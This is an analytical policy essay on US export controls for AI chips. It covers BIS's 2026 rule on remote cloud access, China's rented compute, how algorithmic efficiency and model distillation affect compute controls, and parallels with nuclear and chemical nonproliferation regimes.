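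The nuclear record supports two objections in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* by Rehman (2026), a blogger who claims no legal expertise. First, the bill provides for "periodic" inspections but does not require them to be unannounced, so an owner who knows the date can move chips in or out beforehand. The IAEA uses short-notice inspections for this reason. Second, the deadlines are long. The bill now allows a year for the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original version, and stronger mechanisms could take about four years. At recent growth rates, the stock would increase 81-fold in that time.

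The bill's prospects improved in November 2026, after a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive drew attention to chip smuggling. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding the bill and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. This year's text, which a senior House Republican released on 8 December, would require companies to track their chips, and the House could vote on it within days (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026).

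The committee's version would apply to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country after the requirement takes effect. It would not cover a chip already in a Malaysian data centre until the owner sold or moved it. If the requirement took effect at the end of 2027 and the world's stock of compute kept tripling every year, chips that existed by then would still make up about a third of the stock a year later and a ninth the year after that. The government could cover some of them sooner through software such as Fleet Intelligence, but only where the owner agrees to install it or depends on Nvidia for new chips. Owners of chips already in China have strong reasons to refuse to install it.

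## Does renting chips through the cloud defeat export controls?

A chip can never leave a Malaysian data centre and still be used every day by a company in Beijing, which sends it data and instructions over the internet and receives the results. Until November 2026, American export rules hardly covered this because they applied to the movement of chips, not to the computing done on them.

### How Chinese companies could rent what they could not buy

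In January 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that its rules did not apply to providing computing power through the cloud, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Export rules could apply if a company shipped a processor abroad or let a foreigner download controlled software, but not if the foreigner only ran calculations on a machine that stayed where it was. In 2009 nobody was renting computers to train models that worried governments, and the first controls on AI chips were thirteen years away.

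The gap became more obvious as BIS tightened the rules on buying. Since November 2023, companies headquartered in China have needed a licence for advanced chips. On 31 May 2026 BIS confirmed that this also applies to their subsidiaries in other countries (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). A Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary therefore could not buy a thousand H100s without a licence, but it could rent them from a Malaysian company. BIS added that, until further notice, genuine data-centre operators could keep using the chips they already had (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, 2026).

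By then BIS was watching remote users more closely in China than in Malaysia. Its January 2026 rule on H200 sales to China required exporters to submit lists of intended remote users, according to *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. In August, after the Chinese developer Moonshot released a strong model called Kimi K3, the agency was mapping how Chinese AI companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

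### How much compute Chinese companies rent

ChinaTalk's median estimate puts China's rented compute at about 1.03 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025. That is just over a third of China's total compute, and the largest of its four sources. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates a lower share of 23% for 2026, rising to perhaps 32% the year after, according to the economist Garcia Herrero (2026) in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*.

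These figures are hard to reconcile. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have about 1.8 million H100-equivalents from sources other than renting. If that amount had not grown since, a 23% share would mean about 540,000 rented, roughly half of ChinaTalk's median and below the bottom of its range. The other sources surely did grow in 2026, which narrows the gap. Cloud companies seldom disclose their customers, so both estimates rely heavily on inference.

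About two-thirds of the rented compute is in Southeast Asia. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32% of the working data-centre capacity in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia has a known Chinese owner or tenant. The known share is above 45% in Malaysia and Thailand. Across the four countries, the share would be 63% if every unknown tenant were Chinese. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, is the most important tenant of the region's two largest China-linked operators, and it also uses data centres in Finland.

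Some of the rented chips may be in the United States. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis notes that Chinese companies can legally build data centres there and use them from abroad (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, *No Red Flags*, 2026).

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November BIS released a rule to close most of this gap, and it took effect three days later. BIS (2026) described it as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen a BIS rule that BIS did not write.

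The main provision of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) still controls the movement of chips, but whether a licence is needed depends on who will use them. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they are going to a data centre that will give "a significant volume of computing power" to companies headquartered in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. American export law counts awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller cannot avoid the requirement by not asking. Officials decide applications case by case.

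"Significant" means that the chips serving such customers have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of more than 12 million. The table divides that threshold by each chip's TPP.

| Chip | TPP | Smallest number above the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

A cluster at the threshold, 758 H100s, costs a little over $20 million and draws about a megawatt. Garcia Herrero says the threshold is low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It is low for training large models, since 758 H100s would need about two years for a run the size of GPT-4's. But they are plenty to run a finished model for many users. The threshold is a fixed amount of computing power, so it will allow fewer chips as they get faster.

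A customer might try to stay under the limit by renting a small amount of computing power in each of many data centres. BIS therefore counts linked data centres as one if they share resources and balance work between them as a single system. Unconnected data centres still have separate limits, but splitting rentals among them would let Chinese companies keep little of the computing power they rent today. To keep a million H100-equivalents in portions of 757, they would need more than 1,300 such data centres.

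The rule also applies when a data centre changes its customers. A Malaysian company that bought chips for local banks needs a licence before it offers Alibaba large-scale access to them, even if it bought the chips second-hand. The usual exemption for foreign-made goods with a small share of American content does not apply, according to Morrison Foerster.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or stop. Those that do neither "face future export restrictions". This is a strong threat to a cloud company that has to buy new chips every year, but a weak one to an operator content with the chips it has.

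Online shops and social media companies are exempt when they use the chips for commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that a user sees. BIS considers these systems less of a threat to national security. The exemption could be very valuable to ByteDance, whose main business is recommending videos. The same chip can recommend videos in the evening and train a language model overnight, and a data-centre owner would have to look closely at the work to notice the change.

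Three further parts of the rule deal with ways around it. The licence requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are, unless an American company is buying the chips, and BIS can extend it to other countries. BIS also tightened the checks on factories that make or package advanced chips for designers in countries where a licence is required, which makes it harder for a Chinese company to design its own chip and have it made abroad. Finally, BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, stricter licensing and the blacklisting of the companies involved.

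In the same document BIS formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Biden administration's worldwide licensing system, which BIS had never enforced. The repeal also removed the export control that the rule, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), had placed on the unpublished weights of some advanced models. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS kept the provision that extends American law to advanced chips made anywhere with American technology. Without it, BIS would have much less control over a chip shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre.

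### The first three weeks

Sellers were stricter than the rule, which allowed small rentals. Before the rule appeared, Nvidia had told its cloud partners to keep at least 51% of their business non-Chinese (Downing 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). CNBC found that a week after the rule took effect, companies that sell Nvidia's chips were refusing to supply any cloud company that would rent even part of the new capacity to Chinese customers (Stan 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). A seller cannot easily count how many chips each cloud customer uses, so a blanket refusal is safer.

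Cloud companies that had expected Chinese customers put thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, up for sale. Asian data centres began looking for American customers, and the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. In China, the shortage had already pushed the black-market price of B300 equipment as high as $2.8 million a rack by early November, according to Downing.

Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia asked its server makers to stop shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia. According to these reports, Dell and Supermicro told customers there that they could not fill existing server orders, and banks paused loans for related projects. From public trade statistics alone, Nanos and colleagues estimate that the trade involved is worth at least $11 billion in 2026. SemiAnalysis has also counted $12.58 billion of cloud business delayed or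 cancelled since the rule, according to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Nvidia's data-centre business takes in that much in about eleven days, but the loss falls on a much smaller group of companies.

SemiAnalysis also gives a figure of more than 1.5 gigawatts for restricted Nvidia chips in China, but these are smuggled hardware, which a limit on renting does not cover.

The most exposed companies are Bridge and DayOne, the two biggest China-linked operators. Garcia Herrero writes that they lose both because their main tenants need licences and because they do not qualify for the exemption for American companies. Southeast Asian banks have provided nearly a third of the $48 billion in syndicated loans made to the region's data centres since 2023. 박 (2026) reports in *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects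 the rule to reduce demand for AI computing in the region's existing and planned data centres.

Lawyers object to BIS's claims about whether earlier rentals to Chinese companies had been legal, which Morrison Foerster calls "significant but contestable assertions". Cloud companies had relied on BIS's own opinions. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Threading the US/China Needle*, similarly argues that the Malaysian route was mostly a system the US government had chosen, and for good reasons.

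Others could fairly complain that the rule is too loose, because a sale from Nvidia to a data centre in Texas is not an export, so Chinese customers can apparently still rent chips there. Closing that route would probably require a new law, and Nanos and colleagues expect Congress to take up the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring remote access itself under export control. The rule could also be a bargaining position. China has threatened countermeasures, and its trade truce with the United States ends on 10 January 2027, more than a month before the deadline for existing services.

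### Enrichment and chemicals as services

Countries could benefit from uranium enrichment without owning the machines, though writers who see renting as the great difference between chips and nuclear materials tend to assume otherwise. Most countries with nuclear power have never owned a centrifuge. In 1969 the United States began to offer enrichment as a service. A power company sent in natural uranium, paid for the separative work and got back uranium enriched for reactor fuel, while the United States kept the plant. Around thirty countries now have nuclear power stations, and four suppliers (Russia's Rosatom, the British, Dutch and German company Urenco, France's Orano and China's CNNC) do nearly all the world's enrichment.

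The Nuclear Suppliers Group's members were far more willing to sell enriched fuel under safeguards than the centrifuges to make it. They preferred this arrangement, rather than seeing it as a loophole, because a country that could buy enrichment had less reason to build a plant that could also make bomb material.

A pesticide company without a suitable plant can likewise pay another firm to make an ingredient to its recipe, often from raw materials the pesticide company supplies. The manufacturer keeps the reaction vessels. If the product is on the Australia Group's list, exporting it requires a licence no matter who designed it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also requires a plant that makes more than a set amount of a listed chemical to be declared, even if it makes all of it for other companies.

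In both uranium enrichment and contract chemical manufacturing, governments could let outsiders use the equipment because they controlled what came out of it. An enrichment company might deliver uranium enriched to 4%, and a measurement can confirm that it is not 90%. A contract manufacturer knows which molecule it is making. A cloud company usually doesn't know what its customer is computing, and customers with trade secrets pay for that privacy.

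| | Enrichment | Chemicals made to order | Rented chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the supplier keeps | Centrifuges | Reaction vessels | Chips |
| What the customer gets | Uranium at an agreed level of enrichment | A known chemical | Answers, or a trained model that the supplier may never see |
| What happens when supply stops | The reactor needs new fuel within a year or two | The customer uses up its stock | Rented chips are no longer available, but finished models keep working |

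The nuclear record also suggests that customers who are cut off may try to produce their own supply. In 1974 the United States stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked, and it made some existing contracts conditional, including Brazil's. This was one reason Brazil turned to West Germany the following year for its own enrichment technology. In the 1970s the Shah's government in Iran lent $1 billion towards a French enrichment plant and acquired an indirect 10% share in it, but after the 1979 revolution Iran never received any of the enriched uranium. Iranian officials have cited this ever since as a reason to enrich at home. The argument suits them and doesn't explain why they built plants in secret, but other governments have found it hard to dismiss.

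### What the supplier keeps

Renting weakened the controls. From October 2022 until November 2026, a Chinese developer could rent chips abroad that no supplier was allowed to send to China, and could rent them in the large linked clusters that training requires. In Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2027, combining strict controls on renting, smuggling and H200 sales would double America's advantage in compute.

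Even so, rented chips are the only part of China's compute that suppliers can withdraw. They made up roughly half of the foreign compute Chinese companies were using at the end of 2025. The American government can end most of the rentals in 90 days by threatening to cut off the owners' supply of new chips, but it has no comparable power over the chips in China.

This makes American policy in 2026 look inconsistent. BIS approved the sale of more than 879,000 chips to Chinese companies, which could have kept them for a decade, and later restricted renting out chips even though access to those can still be cut off. The rented chips were often newer and better than an H200, which is a reason for concern. But if a club wants to give an excluded state some access to compute, for income or as part of a deal, it gives up less by renting chips than by selling them.

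An owner can also measure use. It does not have to see a customer's data to work out the largest training run the customer could have completed:

operations ≤ number of chips × seconds rented × peak operations per second

An H100 can do at most about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a customer who rents 10,000 of them for 90 days can do at most about 8 × 10^25 operations. At 40% of peak speed, which is typical of large runs, the total is about 3 × 10^25, one and a half times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The chips' owner can calculate these totals from the chip count and rental time, which it needs for billing anyway. A similar record for a centrifuge plant would help nuclear inspectors in a country they did not trust.

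Cloud companies meter how much computing each customer uses, but a customer can rent from several companies, and none of them can see the total. A government would have to collect their records to work it out. Billing records also don't show what the computing was used for.

This power matters only if a government is prepared to use it. For four years the American government could have restricted rentals and did not, while friendly cloud companies, landlords and banks came to depend on them. The longer that lasts, the more a cut-off would cost these businesses. The customer also learns from a cut-off what Iran learned from the French plant. Some of the money that ByteDance would have paid in Malaysia may now go to Huawei, though Huawei cannot use it quickly. Garcia Herrero reports that the Ascend 950DT and a rival chip from Cambricon perform 55% to 75% below an H100, and that their makers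 must compete with phone and car companies for space in SMIC's factories.

### Finding out who the customer is

A cloud supplier has to know who its customers are to cut off the right ones, and a customer's identity is harder to check than a chip's model number because the supplier may see only a name on a contract. Suppose a company in Beijing owns a holding company in the Cayman Islands, which owns a firm in Singapore, which rents from a reseller, which rents from a data centre in Johor. BIS's rule covers this whole chain because it applies based on where the ultimate parent has its headquarters and includes indirect access. However, the data centre may have dealt only with the reseller.

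BIS expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. They can ask for company registers, find out who pays the bills and check where users log in from, though a customer can hide its location by routing logins through another country. Questions about ownership can stay open for a long time even when the American government is asking them, as they have with Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation for diverting chips.

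A Chinese AI company may also fall outside the rule if it moves its head office to Singapore, even if most of its engineers and investors are still in China. A test based on ownership would catch more of these cases but would be harder to apply. BIS introduced one for a related purpose in September 2025, when it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms they own. It then suspended the change from 10 November 2025 to 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025).

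American officials need the host state's permission to inspect a data centre abroad, such as one in Johor, Malaysia. On 12 November, four days before the rule came out, Malaysia announced that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and the use of powerful chips. Such a law would give its government its own records of who rents which chips. The government might not share those records with the United States, because it wants both American chips and Chinese tenants.

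Nuclear suppliers had less trouble knowing who their customers were and where their product went. An enrichment company has a few dozen customers, nearly all of them power companies with reactors at known locations, and the fuel must be physically delivered there. A cloud company may have thousands of customers and serve them all remotely.

### What the customer takes home

A reactor eventually stops if its enrichment service is cut off. Russia has further control over Iran's power station at Bushehr, where it supplies the fuel and has the right to take it back after use, so that Iran cannot extract the plutonium. No supplier can take back a trained model, because the customer can copy the weights. For a model with a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each, the weights take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and downloads in a little over two hours on a fast office connection.

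A developer that loses its rented chips therefore can't use them to train its next model, but it keeps the last one it trained. It can run that model on the H20s that Chinese companies bought legally or on small rented clusters below the threshold. According to AIAIAI.FYI, SemiAnalysis expects a similar split, with Chinese developers training at home and running models for their users overseas. Training at home will be slower, and a model that nobody can improve falls behind within a year or so.

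Advance notice further reduces the loss. BIS gave existing services 90 days so that data centres could apply for licences and rearrange their business. In that time, a Chinese company with 10,000 rented H100s could finish a training run 50% larger than GPT-4's and download the resulting model.

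## Do better algorithms and copied models make chips replaceable?

A developer that cannot get enough chips can look for methods that need less computing, or start from a model someone else has already trained. Chinese developers have done both, and neither involves a shipment that customs could stop.

### How fast the need for compute falls

Algorithmic efficiency is the AI performance that developers get from a given amount of compute. Researchers usually measure it by how much less compute developers now need to match an older result.

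For some time most writers relied on a 2024 estimate by Anson Ho and colleagues. They compared 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, or fell by a factor of about 2.7 a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the 95% interval for the halving time as 4.5 to 14.3 months.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and no more precise. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* was published in December 2025 by MIRI, an institute that studies the risks of advanced AI. It finds the model with the least training compute at each level of ability and fits a line through these models over time. Its weighted average is a 60-fold gain a year, but its median is 16-fold, because a handful of models determines each line. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts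 the results of many tests on one scale. It estimates a fivefold gain a year using the effect of extra compute in Meta's first LLaMA models, and a fourfold gain using the effect in Llama 2. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) gets about 3.5-fold by a separate method.

In February 2026 Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed this work and gave a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. The range is wide partly because many developers keep their training compute secret and some tune their models to the tests. Older estimates also assumed that all developers were equally skilled at any given time, and correcting this could make progress up to nine times slower. Epoch AI thinks "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name, since much of the gain probably comes from better training data.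 *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 experiment by Dwarkesh Patel and a co-author, supports this. It combined model designs and data sets from 2019 to 2025 and found that the data mattered more. Data is as easy to copy as an algorithm, so the distinction makes little difference to a club that controls chips.

The uncertainty makes a large difference, though. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor *g* each year, a buyer with 1/*r* of the leaders' compute reaches today's leading level after

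years = ln(r) ÷ ln(g)

The table assumes that the buyer's own compute never grows.

| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Buyer with a tenth of the leaders' compute | Buyer with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10 | 1 year | 2 years |
| 50 | 7 months | 14 months |

Cutting a buyer's compute from a tenth to a hundredth means withholding nine-tenths of the chips the buyer had left, but it only doubles the wait. By Epoch AI's best guess, the further cut gains the club one more year.

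### Gains that appear only in large training runs

The table also assumes that a better algorithm helps everyone equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found evidence against this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small models with and without the main improvements of the past decade. Together, the changes they tested yielded less than a tenfold gain, whereas the 2024 estimate implied a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

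They then compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, largely replaced an older one called the LSTM after 2017. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extending these trends to the larger training runs of 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of about 3,400-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the transformer and from a better balance between model size and the amount of data, both of which help more in larger runs. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* illustrates the idea with an algorithm that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and multiplies it by 1,000 at 10^25.

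The experiments used tiny models, with at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the conclusion extends the trend across about five orders of magnitude. But *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) supports the same conclusion with data on 809 full-sized language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Among the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance, and the compute used to train the top model grew almost 5,000-fold. Efficiency mattered much more among weaker models. The compute that major developers needed for a modest score on a general knowledge test fell 50-fold in about two years.

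If large runs gain the most from new algorithms, a small developer catches up more slowly than the table suggests. This would hold back a university or a criminal group much more than a leading Chinese company. DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about 4 × 10^24 operations, according to Epoch AI. That is about 300 times the 2023 level to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their trend.

A shortage of chips could also change what researchers look for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) shows that if progress depended entirely on scale, abilities would eventually stagnate once compute stopped growing. It adds that developers facing a long-term limit on compute might find algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university researchers already do to some extent. Huang made a similar argument about Chinese developers.

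### Denying a capability and keeping a lead

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms and cheaper chips. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less over time, so more developers can reach it. The performance effect is that a given budget buys better performance, which also helps the developer with the largest budget. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By 2021, a student could afford to match the 2017 result, and anyone still willing to spend $1,000 could get a better one.

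Suppose a leading developer trains its model with 10^26 operations, an excluded buyer can manage 10^25, and algorithms become three times as efficient every year. After 2.1 years, the buyer can match the leader's old model. But the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If that continues, the leader will by then be using 29 times as much compute as before, and its algorithms will have improved as much as the buyer's. The buyer, still limited to 10^25 operations, will have the capability that the club wanted to deny it, but the leader will be using 290 times as much compute as the buyer, up from 10 times.

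If the buyer's compute also grows fivefold a year, it stays ten times behind. It then reaches each of the leader's results after a constant delay:

delay = ln(10) ÷ ln(3 × 5) ≈ 0.85 years, or about ten months

With a tenfold yearly gain in efficiency instead of threefold, the delay is seven months.

A club therefore can't keep a capability from a country for good unless progress stops or the country's compute keeps shrinking, but it can keep its members ahead for as long as extra compute produces better models. Pilz and colleagues point out that this advantage disappears where performance has a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a developer with a thousand times more compute could hardly do better. Some dangerous tasks may be similar. If a model can already guide someone through making a weapon, a rival's better model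 does not make the first one less dangerous.

Pilz and colleagues suggest that leading developers should use the delay to prepare, for example by finding and fixing software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They doubt this would work as well in biotechnology, where attackers may have the advantage.

Over a longer period, the access effect could undermine controls on compute altogether. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that these controls would probably become unworkable if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. A gaming card with a third of an H100's speed can perform about 4 × 10^21 operations in a year, roughly 24,000 times too few for a training run of 10^26 operations. If efficiency rose tenfold a year at every scale, then after a little over four years the card could train an equally capable model in a year. If efficiency rose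 threefold a year, this would take about nine years, or longer if the gains came mainly in large runs.

### What DeepSeek showed

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, the following January. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took about 4 × 10^25 operations to train, ten times as many as R1. Yet when R1 came out, it was only 130 days behind the leading closed models on the measure in Raschka (2026), *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*

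General progress in algorithms can hardly explain this. Closing a tenfold gap in 130 days would require efficiency to rise more than 600-fold a year, about ten times MIRI's weighted average. More probably, o1 showed that a particular idea worked and DeepSeek applied it quickly. Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation* also attributes R1's success to how quickly DeepSeek changed direction. Reasoning improved results on some science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, and a developer could add it to an existing model.

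DeepSeek does not stand out for efficiency in general. Mertens and colleagues estimate that it got 2.3 times as much out of its compute as small developers did, while Microsoft, known for its very capable small models, got about 60 times as much.

R1 was a clear case of the access effect. The performance effect was also visible, because OpenAI had announced a stronger successor to o1 a month before R1 appeared. DeepSeek also published its methods, so American companies with more chips could use them.

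DeepSeek's next big release, V4 Pro, was further behind. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind the leading American models (CAISI, 2026), although the tests DeepSeek chose implied a gap of two months. V4 Pro scored almost as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics, but only 44% to GPT-5.5's 78% on an unpublished software test.

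### The gap in late 2026

Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Raschka measures how far behind such a model is by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI uses a similar method with its own index, and Barry applies the method to hacking and computer security in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

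| Models | What the tests cover | Months behind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | General ability | 3 | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General ability | 4 on average | Epoch AI |
| GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Computer security | 6–7 | Barry |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Five fields, with some unpublished tests | 8 | CAISI |
| Best Chinese models since 2023 | General ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

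The Chinese company Moonshot makes Kimi, and its competitor Z.ai makes GLM. When Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, the model was 64 days behind. The December figure is higher because another 29 days passed without a better open-weight model.

Public tests probably understate the gap, because developers can prepare for them. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* finds open models 4–6 months behind on the public ones but 8–10 months behind on the private ones. None of these comparisons includes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

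The delays are roughly as long as the earlier calculation gives for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute, or somewhat shorter. That ratio is realistic for some Chinese companies. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined. It concludes that better efficiency probably cannot make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. Tang Jie of Zhipu has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

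But chips cannot explain the whole gap. Amazon has far more compute than Moonshot, yet on 3 December its open-weight model Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind the leading closed models. That was nearly twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi. A club can take some credit for a Chinese delay of several months, but nobody knows how long the delay would have been without export controls.

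### Copying a finished model

A developer can also save compute by copying a model. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can use the model without repeating the training. Pilz and colleagues call publication irreversible, because the company cannot recall the copies. A club also cannot control a model whose publisher is not a member. A state that cannot legally buy any AI chips could download Kimi K3.1 Pro on the day Moonshot released it, and obtain a model about two months behind the best ones on sale.

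Theft would be worse for the club, because the thief could take a leading model before its owner released it. An insider or a hacker can also copy the weights in far less time than it takes to train a model.

Developers can also copy a model without its weights by training another model on its answers, a method commonly called distillation. A distilled copy of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, kept 97% of its abilities with about 3% of the compute. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on the output of its Claude models. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have gathered around 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of this output, although about 4 billion were enough to pass on much of R1's ability to other models.

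Distilled copies are less reliable outside the subjects they were trained on. One small copy of R1 scored 93% on a mathematics test, close to R1's 97%, but only 49% on graduate-level science questions, against R1's 72%. Epoch AI thinks distillation can shrink a tenfold compute disadvantage by a factor of several, but probably cannot remove it. Developers of reasoning models still need a lot of trial-and-error training. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, did much worse than the leading American models in hacking tests by British and American government institutes.

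A model's owner can limit distillation by blocking suspicious customers or withholding its best model, but it loses sales by doing so. Copying helps a follower catch up more than overtake, since nobody can copy a model that does not yet exist. Like the access effect, copying hurts a club that wants to deny others a capability more than one that wants a lead.

Sastry and colleagues point out that a bomb design is of little use without uranium or plutonium. The AI equivalent of a design would be a paper describing how to train a model, because a reader would still need chips to train one. The model's weights are the finished product, like the bomb itself, except that a company can publish them and still keep its copy.

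### Running a model for many users

Someone who copies a model still needs chips to run it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 8 bits per parameter, fill the memory of at least 13 H100s, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would hold them. Sixteen chips cost about half a million dollars, which is within reach of a small company and far below any limit a club has considered.

The number of chips rises with the amount of work:

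chips = copies at work × tokens per second × operations per token ÷ operations per second per chip

Suppose an army or a company wants to run a million copies of the model at once as software agents. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second, and the model uses 50 billion of its parameters for each token at two operations per parameter, the agents need 5 × 10^18 operations a second. An H100 might manage 2 × 10^14 operations a second, a tenth of its peak at 8 bits, because a chip that writes text spends much of its time waiting for data. The owner would need about 25,000 H100s, costing roughly $750 million, and more if the agents also had to read long documents.

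Chips therefore still limit how widely a state can use a model it has copied. A Chinese company can give its model away more easily than it can serve users worldwide from its own data centres. Chips also limit research, because developers increasingly use many copies of their own models to help build the next one. Epoch AI expects that if this speeds up their work, companies with more compute will pull further ahead.

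This limit is also loosening. *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures how fast prices fall for open-weight models, which any company can offer, and subtracts the part due to cheaper chips. The remaining efficiency gain is about threefold a year, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). At that rate, the million agents would need about 8,000 H100s after one year and fewer than 3,000 after two.

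A dangerous task may need very little computing. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. A year earlier, Epoch AI had found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the leading models from at most a year before. A club therefore has no practical way to stop someone from running a single agent, although it can make it hard to run a million.

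### Substitutes in the earlier cases

CFC users also found ways to do without the controlled product, and the Montreal Protocol worked largely because they did. Refrigerator buyers only wanted cold food, so chemical companies could offer other gases that cooled almost as well and did much less harm. The first replacements still damaged the ozone layer a little. Later ones didn't, but they warmed the climate, so in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those too. Each substitute made it easier for governments to accept the next limit.

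A military laboratory that cannot buy H100s wants the capability that the club is trying to deny it. If it gets that capability from a better algorithm or a copied model, the substitute defeats the club's purpose. Only customers with harmless aims resemble the refrigerator owners. If an online shop can recommend products using fewer or weaker chips, it loses little by switching and does not undermine the club's purpose.

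Nuclear programmes found substitutes of this harmful kind. Pakistan, for example, switched from plutonium to enriched uranium. Enrichment also became more efficient. Centrifuge plants use about a fiftieth of the electricity of the older plants that the United States built during and after the Second World War, and they are much easier to hide. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest test score had fallen by the same factor, but the nuclear industry took decades to achieve its gain. Even with better centrifuges, enrichment still requires uranium, which inspectors can count.

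Makers of chemical weapons looked for ingredients that no list covered. As suppliers tightened their controls in the 1980s, Iraq tried to make its own precursors from more basic chemicals. The Soviet Union secretly developed the Novichok nerve agents, which the Chemical Weapons Convention's original schedules did not name. The Convention's members added them in 2019, after a former Russian spy was poisoned in Salisbury, England, in 2018.

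The Australia Group could likewise add new precursors to its list, because a substitute chemical is still a product that someone has to make and ship. But American export rules generally exempt information that its owner has published, so a similar group for chips would have no new item to list when DeepSeek publishes a better training method or Moonshot releases a model.

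## How do existing and proposed chip coalitions deal with these differences?

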